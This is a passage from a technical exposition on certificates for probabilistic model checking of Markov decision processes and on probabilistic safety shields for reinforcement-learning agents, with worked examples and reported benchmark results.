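- Flow, for each non-target state s: Σ_a y(s, a) − Σ_{t,b} P(t, b, s) · y(t, b) ≤ start(s)
- Bound, for each target set F_i: Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, F_i) · y(s, a) ≥ r_i
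- Sign: every y(s, a) is at least 0.

Any vector y that meets these conditions is a certificate for yes. In the example with three actions and two targets, the vector (0.5, 0, 0.5) certifies the bounds (0.55, 0.25). The checker computes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the flow, 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.55 for P1 and 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 for P2.

Returning y makes the answer easier to check than returning the scheduler. To check y, the user only has to evaluate each condition once. To check a scheduler, the user has to compute the probabilities it achieves, which means solving a system of equations if the model has loops. Normalising y also gives the scheduler.

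### Deriving the certificate for no

Suppose the conditions have no solution. Farkas' lemma then provides a multiplier x(s) ≥ 0 for the flow condition of each state and a multiplier w_i ≥ 0 for each bound. Multiplying the flow conditions by x(s), adding them up and collecting the terms for each action gives

Σ_{s,a} y(s, a) · (x(s) − Σ_t P(s, a, t) · x(t)) ≤ x(initial state),

where t runs over the non-target states. Doing the same with the bounds gives

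Σ_{s,a} y(s, a) · Σ_i w_i · P(s, a, F_i) ≥ Σ_i w_i · r_i.

These two lines contradict each other if the multipliers satisfy

- x(s) ≥ Σ_t P(s, a, t) · x(t) + Σ_i w_i · P(s, a, F_i) for every state s and action a
- x(initial state) < Σ_i w_i · r_i.

This is because the left side of the first line is then at least the left side of the second, so x(initial state) would have to be at least Σ_i w_i · r_i.

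A certificate for no consists of one weight for each constraint and one number x(s) for each state s. The weights act as rewards for reaching the targets, and x(s) is an upper bound on the expected reward from s onward under any scheduler. If the bound at the initial state is below the weighted sum of the requested probabilities, no scheduler can meet all the constraints.

Every query has exactly one of the two kinds of certificate. A simple certifying algorithm looks for a certificate for yes and, if none exists, looks for a certificate for no. Both searches are linear programs, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

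### Checking a refusal by hand

In the three-action example with bounds (0.4, 0.6), the weighted search found the weights 3 for P1 and 5 for P2. The certificate contains these weights and the number x(s) = 4 for the only non-target state. The checker confirms that no action scores more than 4: a1 scores 3 · 0.6 = 1.8, a2 scores 5 · 0.8 = 4 and a3 scores 3 · 0.5 + 5 · 0.5 = 4. Meeting both bounds would require a score of at least 3 · 0.4 + 5 · 0.6 = 4.2, so the certificate is a valid proof that no scheduler meets both.

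x(s) doesn't have to be exact, since any value that is at least 4 and less than 4.2 passes the check. Badly chosen weights fail the check and leave the question open. With weights (1, 1), for example, a3 scores 1, and the score required by the request is also exactly 1.

If a failed a1 leads back to s, the condition for a1 contains x(s) on both sides. With weights (1, 1) and x(s) = 1, the checker verifies that 1 ≥ 0.6 + 0.4 · 1 for a1, 1 ≥ 0.8 for a2 and 1 ≥ 1 for a3. If the request is (0.8, 0.3), its weighted sum is 1.1, which exceeds x(s), so the answer is no. The checker only has to substitute x(s) once, even though the model checker had to account for any number of repeated attempts at a1 when computing it.

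For strict bounds, it is enough that x(s) equals the weighted sum of the bounds. For example, the weights (5, 1) show that no scheduler reaches P1 with probability *more than* 0.55 and P2 with probability *more than* 0.25, because x(s) and the weighted sum are both 3. In this case the checker must also verify that at least one weight is positive. Otherwise an all-zero certificate would pass for every request, since 0 ≤ 0.

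### Certificates that fail in loops

The certificates above are valid even if the MDP has end components. The corresponding certificates for the opposite bounds can be invalid in that case, so Baier and colleagues restrict them to MDPs whose only end components are the targets.

For a claim that every scheduler reaches at least one of several targets with at least a given probability, the natural certificate reverses the inequalities. Each x(s) is at most the score of every action in s, and x(initial state) is at least the weighted sum of the bounds.

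This fails for the robot with two rooms when the single target set is {goal, crash, stuck}, with weight 1 and bound 1. Setting x = 1 in both rooms passes every check, because each route leads to the target set with probability 1 and so scores 1, and moving leads to the other room, where x is also 1. These values would prove that every scheduler eventually takes one of the routes, which is false because the robot can move back and forth forever.

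The reverse problem arises with claims that some scheduler keeps probabilities below given upper bounds. Such a claim can be true but have no certificate. Like the balance equations earlier, the flow conditions require the robot to take a route, although it could avoid both crash and stuck by never taking one.

Both problems disappear if we build the MEC quotient first. In the robot's quotient, "stay" leads to a state outside the target set and has value 0, so the false certificate with x = 1 fails the check. The labels and ranks that certify the MEC decomposition also certify the quotient.

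The quotient also gives a short proof that the drone cannot deliver with probability at least 0.8 and avoid a crash with probability at least 0.95. If delivery has weight 1 and avoiding a crash has weight 4, a successful delivery earns 5 because it meets both goals, while being stranded or staying forever earns 4.

| Action in the quotient | Score |
|---|---|
| direct | 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 |
| detour | 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 4 = 4.5 |
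| stay | 4 |

The request needs 0.8 + 4 · 0.95 = 4.6, which is more than any action scores.

### Long-run averages

The same approach works for bounds on expected long-run averages. A solution of the two-phase linear program certifies a yes, apart from small changes that Baier and colleagues made for a later purpose. For a no, each state needs two numbers, a gain g(s) and a bias b(s). In the form that refuses lower bounds v_i on the averages of rewards r_i, the conditions for every state and action are

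- g(s) ≥ Σ_t P(s, a, t) · g(t)
- g(s) + b(s) ≥ Σ_t P(s, a, t) · b(t) + Σ_i w_i · r_i(s, a)

and g(initial state) must be less than Σ_i w_i · v_i.

The gain is an upper bound on the weighted average, and the bias accounts for temporary ups and downs. For example, a system that alternates between rewards of 0 and 2 has an average of 1. A gain of 1 alone would fail the check in the state with reward 2, but it passes if that state's bias is one higher than the other's. Over n steps, all the biases cancel except the first and last, so their effect on the average vanishes as n grows.

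In the example where a run can stay in P1 or move permanently to P2, suppose a scheduler must spend at least 60% of its time, in expectation, staying in P1 and at least 60% staying in P2. With weights (1, 1), a gain of 1 and a bias of 0 everywhere, every action passes the certificate's check, so the two expected fractions can add up to at most 1. Meeting both requirements would take a total of at least 1.2, so no scheduler can do it.

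### Properties of infinite runs

Many requirements concern the order of events or what happens infinitely often, such as "every request is eventually answered". A property of infinite runs is ω-regular if a finite automaton can recognise it by reading the run and checking which of the automaton's states recur forever. The 2025 paper by Baier and colleagues gives certificates for joint queries about such properties. They have the following parts:

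1. The product of the MDP with the automata. It needs no separate certificate, because a checker can compare each of its transitions with the originals.
2. A certificate for the product's MEC decomposition.
3. A list of which sets of properties a run can satisfy together by staying in each MEC, with evidence for the list.
4. A certificate for the reachability query in the quotient, where each listed set has its own "stay" action.

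The evidence in part 3 depends on the verdict. For a yes, each listed set of properties needs an end component inside the MEC that satisfies all of them. Labels like those for the MEC decomposition prove that this end component is strongly connected. The list may omit possible sets, because omitting them only takes options away from the scheduler.

For a no, the list may instead include impossible sets, since extra options only make a no harder to prove, but the certificate must show that every set left out is impossible. The Rabin conditions in these queries consist of pairs (F, E), where the run must keep visiting F and eventually stay in E. For every way of choosing one pair from each condition, the certificate gives a certified MEC decomposition of the part of the model whose states lie in all the chosen sets E. The checker then confirms that each of these MECs contains no state from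 at least one of the chosen sets F.

Suppose a scheduler can move between P1 and P2 in both directions and can also stay in either state, so the two states form one MEC. Property A requires visiting P1 infinitely often, property B requires eventually staying in P2 forever, and each must hold with probability at least 0.5. The certificate lists {A}, with P1 and its loop as evidence, and {B}, with P2 and its loop. The merged state has one "stay" action for each set, and taking each action with probability 0.5 meets both bounds.

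If both bounds rise to 0.6, the certificate has to show that no run satisfies both A and B. B rules out P1 in the long run, which leaves only P2, and P2 does not satisfy A. With weights (1, 1), every remaining option therefore has a weighted sum of at most 1, but the bounds require at least 1.2.

The size of these certificates is linear in the size of the product MDP but exponential in the number of constraints. Much shorter certificates for the omissions probably don't exist in general. Deciding whether some end component satisfies several Rabin conditions is NP-complete, so short proofs that none does would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

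The weighted search can produce the reachability part. When the answer is no, the search has already computed the weights and the value of each state. When the answer is yes, Baier and colleagues add a step that computes the expected visits for each scheduler the search found, then mixes these visits in the same proportions as the schedulers. For (0.55, 0.25), averaging (1, 0, 0) for a1 and (0, 0, 1) for a3 gives the vector (0.5, 0, 0.5) again.

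### Witnessing subsystems

A certificate proves a verdict but may not help an engineer understand it. A witnessing subsystem can help by showing a part of the model that is enough to satisfy the query. It keeps some of the states, including the initial one, and redirects every transition to a removed state so that it leads to a state that counts as failure. The junction and the delivered state are enough to show that the drone can deliver with probability at least 0.9.

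A subsystem can certify only lower bounds. Runs that stay within it have the same probability in the full model, and all other runs count as failures, so the probability of success in the full model is at least as high. Deleting the crashed state would make a subsystem satisfy any upper bound on the probability of crashing, even if the full model violates the bound. This is another reason Baier and colleagues rewrite all constraints as lower bounds.

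In a certificate that some scheduler meets lower bounds on reachability, the states with positive expected visits form a witnessing subsystem. Finding a smallest subsystem therefore means finding a certificate with as many zeros as possible. This takes a mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for each state to indicate whether the subsystem keeps it.

Claims about every scheduler tend to need larger subsystems, because they must hold even for a scheduler that goes straight to a deleted part. If a subsystem keeps only part of a MEC, a scheduler can leave that part and fail with probability 1. The kept states are then useless, so a smallest subsystem keeps either the whole MEC or none of it. For claims about some scheduler, a smallest subsystem can keep just part of a MEC. The 2025 paper gives a program for this case too, but the team's tool does not implement it.

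### The 2024 experiments

Baier and colleagues tested their certificates with a Python prototype that uses Storm to read models and merge MECs, and Gurobi to solve the programs. The table shows the largest version of each model in the reachability and safety tests. Times are averages in seconds, and the last column gives the size of the smallest subsystem found, as a share of the original states.

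| Model | States | Query | Building | Solving | Storm alone | Smallest subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 656 | some scheduler | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 11.7% |
| Client-server | 10,610 | some scheduler | 13.8 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.9% |
| FireWire | 14,727 | some scheduler | 12.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| FireWire | 14,727 | every scheduler | 8.3 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 2.2% |
| Zeroconf | 12,881 | every scheduler | 72.3 | 0.05 | not supported | 0.2% |

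Solving for the certificate took under 0.1 seconds for most models and just under two seconds in the slowest cases, which involved long-run averages. A certifying algorithm may need to solve a second program to determine whether to certify a yes or a no, and that took about as long as solving the first. Most of the time went into building the linear program, including constructing the product in Python. Storm verified most queries in less than 0.1 seconds without producing a certificate, but it returned errors for some of the client-server queries.

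Small subsystems were much harder to find. All the searches for the "some scheduler" queries on consensus and FireWire reached the five-minute limit, so the table gives the best subsystem found by then. The smallest one for FireWire had only about 89 of the 14,727 states. Zeroconf was easier, and the search found a subsystem of about 29 states after seven seconds.

Subsystem size also depends on the bound. For the "every scheduler" query on FireWire, the subsystems ranged from 2% of the model to all of it as the bound varied between 0.01 and 0.5. For the dining philosophers, all the "every scheduler" queries about long-run averages produced subsystems that contained the whole model and so explained nothing. For the "some scheduler" queries on the same models, the subsystems had about 1% to 2% of the states.

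### The 2025 tool

The team's later C++ tool computes and checks its certificates in exact arithmetic. Baier and colleagues compared running times with and without certificates on 165 instances of ω-regular queries. Certification at most doubled the running time for many queries, but increased it far more in a few cases. They attribute this variation to the MECs of the product, whose structure depends on the automata as well as the model.

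The team also looked for smallest subsystems in systems without choices, where they could use unambiguous automata, which are more compact than deterministic ones. A deterministic automaton has exactly one possible next state for each input, while an unambiguous automaton may have several, provided that at most one sequence of states leads to acceptance. They tested this on a ring of seven processes that pass tokens until only one token is left. The property was that the ring reaches this stable state and had seven tokens exactly k steps earlier.

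For k = 12, the unambiguous automaton had 14 states and the deterministic one had 4,098. The unambiguous version found a smallest subsystem in 110 seconds, while the deterministic version exceeded the ten-minute limit. Across the twelve values of k from 3 to 14, the unambiguous version finished for nine and the deterministic version for three. The advantage depends on the translation from formulas to automata. At k = 13, the translator no longer produced a small unambiguous automaton, and both versions timed out.

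### Fixed-point certificates and a verified checker

A checker may itself contain bugs, so Chatterjee and colleagues proved theirs correct in Isabelle/HOL and generated executable code from the proof. The checker handles single-objective queries, which concern the best or worst probability of reaching a target or the expected reward before reaching it.

These certificates bound the value of every state from above and below. For the highest probability of reaching a target, the upper bound x resembles a certificate for a "no" answer with a single weight. For every state s and every action, x(s) must be at least the average of x over the next states. The true values are the smallest solution of the optimality equations, so they cannot exceed x.

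A lower bound needs more evidence because of false solutions in loops. In the robot's two rooms, x = 1 satisfies the equations although the best probability of reaching the goal is 0.9. The certificate therefore adds a rank for each state, with rank 0 at the target. Every other state with a positive x(s) must have an action that

- has an average of at least x(s) over its next states, and
- may lead to a state of lower rank.

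With x = 0.9 in both rooms, p can have rank 1, because the short route has an average of 0.9 and may reach the goal. Room q can have rank 2, because it can move to p. With x = 1, the short route's average is too low, so p can only use the move to q, and q can only use the move to p. Each room would then need a higher rank than the other, which is impossible.

These ranks handle end components without certifying the whole MEC decomposition, so the certificates are shorter than those that must certify it. The certificates also give bounds for every state, whereas the original Farkas certificates bound only the initial one, but they do not cover joint queries. On 72 single-objective benchmarks, Baier and colleagues found that fixed-point certificates were faster to compute than their own, which also require calculating expected visits. Both tools always produced valid certificates when they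 used exact methods.

Rounding makes it harder to get certificates from interval iteration. An estimate that is accurate to many digits can still violate an inequality by a tiny amount, and the exact checker then rejects it. Chatterjee and colleagues tried two remedies. One rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The other, called smoothing, mixes each new estimate with the previous one, which helps keep the estimates moving in one direction but slows convergence. The best version of interval iteration they tested combined both remedies and gave the previous estimate a weight of 5%.

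Together, this version and exact policy iteration certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with upper and lower bounds that differed by at most one part in a million. (The paper's counts for the two groups of benchmarks, 366 and 71, add up to 437, not 447.) Neither method was best on every model. Producing certificates usually made policy iteration take less than twice as long and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as long.

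With policy iteration, producing the certificates and checking them with the verified checker took roughly twice as long as producing them alone, and more instances ran out of time or memory. The checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million. Much of that time went to reading the files. During development, the checks exposed bugs in the team's own additions to Storm.

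### The model is still an assumption

Even a verified checker only proves a statement about the MDP it receives. Users normally describe a system in a modelling language, and a program translates the description into states and probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify this translation or the code that exports and reads the files. A mistake in either could produce a valid certificate for the wrong MDP.

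The description of the Markov decision process may also be wrong. Suppose a certificate shows that a drone can deliver with probability 0.7 and crash with probability 0.05 by choosing the direct route or the detour with equal probability. If bad weather causes a crash on 20% of direct flights instead of 10%, the same scheduler crashes with probability 0.1. The certificate is still valid for the original table, so checking its inequalities cannot reveal the error.

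With a certificate, it takes little computation to check whether a verdict still holds after a known correction to the model. In the drone example, the proof that the request is impossible has a margin of 0.1, since the best score is 4.5 and meeting the request requires 4.6. If new data show that direct flights succeed with probability 0.91, their score rises to 4.55 and the same weights still prove the request impossible. At 0.92 the score reaches 4.6, so the request is still impossible but proving it requires new weights.

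## A five-state system on which no shield is both safe and fully permissive

A certificate applies to a fixed scheduler. Many controllers instead come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy (its learned scheduler) to earn more. The policy changes throughout training, and the neural network that represents it may be too large to analyse. A shield is a separate component that monitors the agent and forbids or replaces actions so that a safety constraint holds, whatever the agent has learned.

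*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. This is simple if the learning algorithm accepts such a list, as versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It works with any agent, even one that has finished training. During training, however, the agent may attribute the reward for the replacement to the action it proposed, so the reward should be tied to the action that was carried out.

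### Shields that forbid every risk

The classical shield forbids any action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn to save energy. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

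The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres can drain away before the valve may open again.

A program can find such rules by treating the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst possible outcome. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds any state where every available action could lead into the set, until none remain to add. The remaining states form the "winning region", and the shield allows an action exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in that region. As with end components, the calculation depends only on which transitions are possible. It can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the tank's energy use.

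This shield is safe, because every state in the winning region has an allowed action and no allowed action leads out of the region. It is also fully permissive, meaning it never changes a policy that already meets the constraint. An action that may lead out of the region has a positive probability of reaching a state where the agent can no longer rule out disaster. A policy with no risk therefore never takes such an action, so the shield never changes it.

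The drawback is that the agent cannot take any risks. At the junction, a classical shield against crashes forbids the drone from flying direct, so the drone can deliver with probability at most 0.5. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no such shield exists.

### Comparing risks one step at a time

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a more liberal rule, the δ-shield. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest probability of disaster that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Call this the action's risk. The shield allows action a if

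δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 they all do. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a choice.

The rule is easy to apply but guarantees no overall bound. Heck, Macák and colleagues, whose 2026 theorem is the main subject below, use a small example that shows why. (The names of states and actions are changed.)

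| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| first | risky | dead 0.1, second 0.9 |
| first | careful | second 1 |
| second | risky | dead 0.1, third 0.9 |
| second | careful | third 1 |
| third | go | dead 0.1, safe 0.9 |

Suppose the agent may die with probability at most 0.2. Two careful actions give a probability of 0.1, one careful and one risky action give 0.19, and two risky actions give 0.271. The agent may therefore take either risky action but not both. In each of the first two states, the risky action has a risk of 0.19 and the careful one has a risk of 0.1. If δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, the δ-shield allows both risky actions and the agent can exceed the bound. If δ is larger, the shield forbids both, although taking just one would satisfy the bound. No value of δ works, because whether the agent can safely take the risky action in the second state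 depends on what it did in the first.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to disaster with high probability, because they calculate an action's risk by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. They also consider rating each action by its worst continuation and blocking it if the resulting risk exceeds a fixed threshold. This would give a guarantee, but some states might then have no permitted action.

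A shield that applies a fixed risk threshold, assuming the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, has the same weakness as the δ-shield. Könighofer and colleagues describe a chain of four states, each with a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1, where the total risk must not exceed 0.1. The shield allows the risky action in every state because the risk stays within the limit if the agent plays safe from then on. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. They still prefer this kind of shield to one that remembers past risks, which they consider conservative and hard to compute.

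Such shields can help a great deal in practice. Jansen and colleagues tested shields that look ten steps ahead in Pac-Man. During training in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, the figures were 7% and 1%, as looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the shielded agent from being surrounded. In a warehouse with several forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

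### The impossibility theorem

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better shield could enforce a bound such as 0.2 as cleanly as the classical shield enforces a bound of 0. In their framework, a shield receives the history of the current run, including the probabilities with which the agent made its earlier choices, and the probabilities the agent proposes for its next action. It returns the probabilities to use for that action.

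They call a shield safe if every policy meets the bound after the shield corrects it. A shield is permissive in their strong sense if it does not change any policy that already meets the bound. They prove that for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is a loop-free MDP with five states on which no shield has both properties.

For a bound of 0.5, a coin toss leads to one of two states, each with a careful and a fatal action:

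| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | toss | heads 0.5, tails 0.5 |
| heads | careful | safe 1 |
| heads | fatal | dead 1 |
| tails | careful | safe 1 |
| tails | fatal | dead 1 |

Suppose some shield is both safe and fully permissive, and consider an agent that would take the fatal action in both states. The shield either changes the agent's choice in "heads" or does not.

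- If the shield changes the choice, consider a second agent that takes the fatal action in "heads" and the careful one in "tails". It dies with probability 0.5, which meets the bound. When a run reaches "heads", its history and proposal are the same as the reckless agent's, so the shield changes its choice too. The shield is then not fully permissive.
- If the shield leaves the choice alone, it must change the reckless agent's choice in "tails", because that agent would otherwise die with probability 1. Now consider an agent that is careful in "heads" and takes the fatal action in "tails". It also meets the bound, and in "tails" the shield cannot distinguish it from the reckless agent. The shield therefore changes its choice as well, and again is not fully permissive.

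Both cases contradict the assumption. More memory or computing power wouldn't help, because the missing information is what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A program that could read the whole policy in advance could compute its total risk, but that would be ordinary verification of a fixed scheduler.

Changing only the first step adapts the example to other bounds. For a bound of 0.1, the first step can lead to "heads", "tails" and "dead" with probability 0.05 each, and to "safe" otherwise. One fatal action then brings the total risk to exactly 0.1, and two bring it to 0.15.

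### A triangle and a rectangle

Expected visits give a picture of the same argument. In the coin example, let y1 be the expected number of times that the agent takes the fatal action in "heads", and y2 the same for "tails". Each can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the possible pairs (y1, y2) fill a square. The safety bound is a single linear inequality,

y1 + y2 ≤ 0.5,

and the pairs that satisfy it form a triangle, half of the square.

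A shield can limit y1 in "heads" and y2 in "tails", but neither limit can depend on the other value. If it allows a range of values for each, it allows every combination of them, so the allowed pairs form a rectangle. A safe shield's rectangle must lie inside the triangle, while a fully permissive shield's rectangle must cover it. The only rectangle in the square that covers the triangle is the square itself, which includes the corner (0.5, 0.5), where the agent always dies. The largest rectangle that fits inside the triangle covers only half of its area.

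With a bound of 0, the triangle shrinks to the point (0, 0), which a shield can enforce separately in each state. The classical shield can therefore be both safe and fully permissive.

Solving the linear program avoids this difficulty because it sets y1 and y2 together and produces a single scheduler. A shield has to respond to any agent, one run at a time.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

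Since no shield can in general be both safe and fully permissive, Heck and colleagues give up part of one property or the other. Their optimistic shield calculates as if the agent had behaved as safely as possible on every branch that the current run did not take, and their pessimistic shield as if it had behaved as dangerously as possible there.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk. Let low(s) be the lowest achievable probability of disaster from state s. Each choice adds

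(probability of the run so far) · (average of low over the next states − low of the current state).

The budget is the safety bound minus low(initial state). While the total stays within the budget, the shield accepts the agent's choices. If a choice would push the total over the budget, the shield removes all but the safest actions from that choice.

In the chain with two risky actions and a bound of 0.2, low is 0.1 in each of the first three states, so the budget is 0.1. Suppose the agent picks "risky" or "careful" in the first state with probability 1/2 each. The lowest achievable risk is then 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is within the budget, so the optimistic shield accepts the choice.

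The pessimistic shield measures incurred safety, which is how far the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible risk. This risk starts at 0.271, and the agent must lower it by 0.071 before the shield lets it take risks. The even mix lowers it to 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305, a reduction of only 0.0405. The shield therefore rejects the mix and requires the agent to choose "careful" with certainty. That choice lowers the highest possible risk by 0.081, so the shield then accepts any choice in the second state.

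The optimistic shield can let an agent break the bound. Suppose the agent chooses "risky" in the second state after its even mix. If its first action was risky, this run has probability 0.45 so far, and the second risky action adds 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0405 to the incurred risk. If its first action was careful, the run has probability 0.5 and the addition is 0.045. The totals are 0.0855 and 0.09, both within the budget, but each leaves out the extra risk on the other branch. Since the agent takes the risky action on both branches, it dies with probability 0.2305.

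The two shields differ even more in the coin example. The optimistic shield allows both fatal actions, so a reckless agent dies with probability 1, although the bound is 0.5. The pessimistic shield allows neither, even though allowing one would still meet the bound.

The optimistic shield is fully permissive, and the choices it allows on any single run are compatible with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is safe, and it interferes only if the choices on the current run are compatible with some unsafe policy.

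### Saturated shields

A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the coin example, these shields correspond to the rectangles inside the triangle that touch its sloping side. One allows the fatal action freely in "heads" and never in "tails". Another allows it with probability up to 1/2 in both. In general, the shield can allow it with probability up to p in "heads" and up to 1 − p in "tails", for any p from 0 to 1. (The published formula puts the second limit on the careful action by mistake.)

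None of these shields is best for every agent, so a designer has to decide where to use the permitted risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent instead chooses safety levels for the next states in advance.

Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield for every bound that some policy can meet. For systems with loops, the proof uses the axiom of choice and provides no algorithm. They therefore build shields that get closer to a saturated one as they receive more data.

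### Building a shield from logs or while the agent runs

The offline method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It goes through a log of what an agent proposed in each situation and tries to permit one proposal at a time, together with the earlier choices that lead to it. After each addition, it computes the highest risk any agent could now run under the shield. It works backwards from the longest histories, taking the worst permitted choice at each point and assuming the safest behaviour after the permissions end. If the result exceeds the bound, the method withdraws the addition.

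Suppose the log for the coin example contains the fatal action in "heads" and then the fatal action in "tails". Permitting the first raises the highest risk to 0.5, which is acceptable. Permitting the second as well would raise it to 1, so the program rejects the second. If the order were reversed, the program would permit only the fatal action in "tails". Permitting a poor choice early in the log can therefore prevent the program from permitting a more useful one later.

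The online method does this while the agent is running but updates the shield only between episodes. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it in the next episode.

Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. Suppose it starts out allowing only careful actions. If the coin lands on heads, the update would permit the fatal action there, because the highest risk under the new shield is only 0.5. If the coin lands on tails, the same calculation would permit the fatal action there instead. An agent could then take the fatal action whichever way the coin lands and die with probability 1, even though every shield in the calculation was safe. This cannot happen with updates between episodes, because the shield is fixed before the coin toss.

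### The experiments

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models: a slippery 5 × 3 corridor with a pit (15 states), a power-management system (797 states), and two drone-delivery grids (1,859 and about 87,000 states). They used three agents on each model. The greedy agent maximised its reward and ignored safety, the timid agent had learned from modified rewards to prefer safe choices, and the random agent chose each action with equal probability.

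The table shows the risk with each shield and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield is a variant that uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

| Model and agent | Bound | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2.0%) | 0 (2.0%) | 0.100 (20.4%) | 0.100 (20.2%) |
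| Power, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77.1%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.047 (83.9%) | 0.050 (84.8%) |
| Drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (20.7%) | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.160 (53.8%) | 0.200 (65.6%) |
| Drone, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0 (72.2%) | 0.052 (83.9%) | 0 (72.2%) | 0 (72.2%) |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16.0%) | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.197 (73.3%) | 0.200 (74.3%) |

For the greedy drone, the offline shield allowed about three times as many choices as the classical one and used all of the permitted risk. The additive δ-shield allowed nearly every choice and broke the bound. On the large drone grid, the δ-shield happened to meet the bound of 0.2 and was more permissive than the offline shield. But with the random agent on that grid and a bound of 0.05, the risk was 0.101.

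The original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical one throughout. In all four models the agent can avoid risk entirely at the start, so the shield compares each action's risk with 0 and rejects any action with a higher risk.

The offline shield was trained on a million steps of the same agent it was then used to shield, so it would probably allow fewer of the choices of an agent that behaves differently. It also brought no improvement for the random drone, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so a permission tied to one history is seldom useful again. A memoryless shield, which applies each permission whenever the agent is in the same state, allowed 81.2% of the random drone's choices at a risk of 0.027. But it allowed only 23.9% of the greedy drone's choices, while the offline shield allowed 65.6%.

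The pessimistic shield was hardly different from the classical one. The optimistic shield did worst with random agents. In the corridor with a bound of 0.05, the random agent reached the pit with probability 0.731, almost the same as the 0.733 without a shield. Random choices spread the probability over so many runs that each run is very unlikely, which keeps the incurred risk on any one of them small.

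All the shields were fast enough for many uses, although the software was a Python prototype running on a single processor core. Counting simulation time, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800. Longer episodes slow the online shield. On the smaller drone grid, it handled 700 queries per second with episodes of 50 steps and 300 with episodes of 200. No shield needed more than 500 MB of additional memory.

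### Safe but going nowhere

These guarantees concern only what the agent must avoid. The robot from the earlier example can move between two rooms, p and q. Suppose a shield must keep its probability of crashing or getting stuck to at most 0.04. Under its policy, the robot always takes the short route when in p and the long route when in q.

The short route fails with probability 0.1, so any safe shield must interfere. The shields of Heck and colleagues replace the blocked choice with the safest action, which is moving to q. The long route from q fails with probability 0.3, so the shield sends the robot back to p. The robot circles forever and never reaches the goal, although it tries to leave at every step. A scheduler that takes the short route with probability 0.4 and otherwise circles forever would meet the same safety bound and reach the goal with probability 0.36.

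These shields also don't correct a robot that chooses to circle. In any end component without disaster states, the lowest achievable risk is the same in every state, because a scheduler can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Actions inside the component therefore never raise this risk and always count as safest. None of these shields forbids them, so an agent can stay in the component indefinitely.

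A shield against crashes can wait until a dangerous action is about to happen. When a goal has no deadline, a shield that forces progress has no such moment to wait for, because a robot that has circled a thousand times may still leave on the next round. Könighofer and colleagues point out that such a shield may always be acting too early. There is also no most permissive limit on the number of rounds, because allowing one more would still leave time to reach the goal.

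A safety shield is enough in one case, when the agent is ε-greedy, meaning that it picks a random action with some small probability ε at every step. Such an agent eventually tries every action the shield allows, so the shield only has to keep it out of states from which the goal is unreachable. This ensures progress where the goal remains reachable, but it doesn't guarantee a particular probability of success.

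Suppose a shield only has to keep the robot's crash probability to at most 0.04, and the robot should reach the goal with probability at least 0.75. Let the robot prefer moving in p and the long route in q, with ε = 0.1. It leaves the rooms with probability 1 but takes the short route with a total probability of about 0.05. It therefore crashes with probability about 0.005 and reaches the goal with probability about 0.71, which is below the required 0.75.

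A deadline makes the requirement easier to enforce. "Reach the goal within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a run violates it at a definite time. A shield can therefore treat a missed deadline as another disaster state. But one bound on the combined probability of a crash or a missed deadline does not limit crashes separately. A combined bound of 0.25 would let the robot take the short route every time and crash with probability 0.1.

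### Shields that also enforce progress

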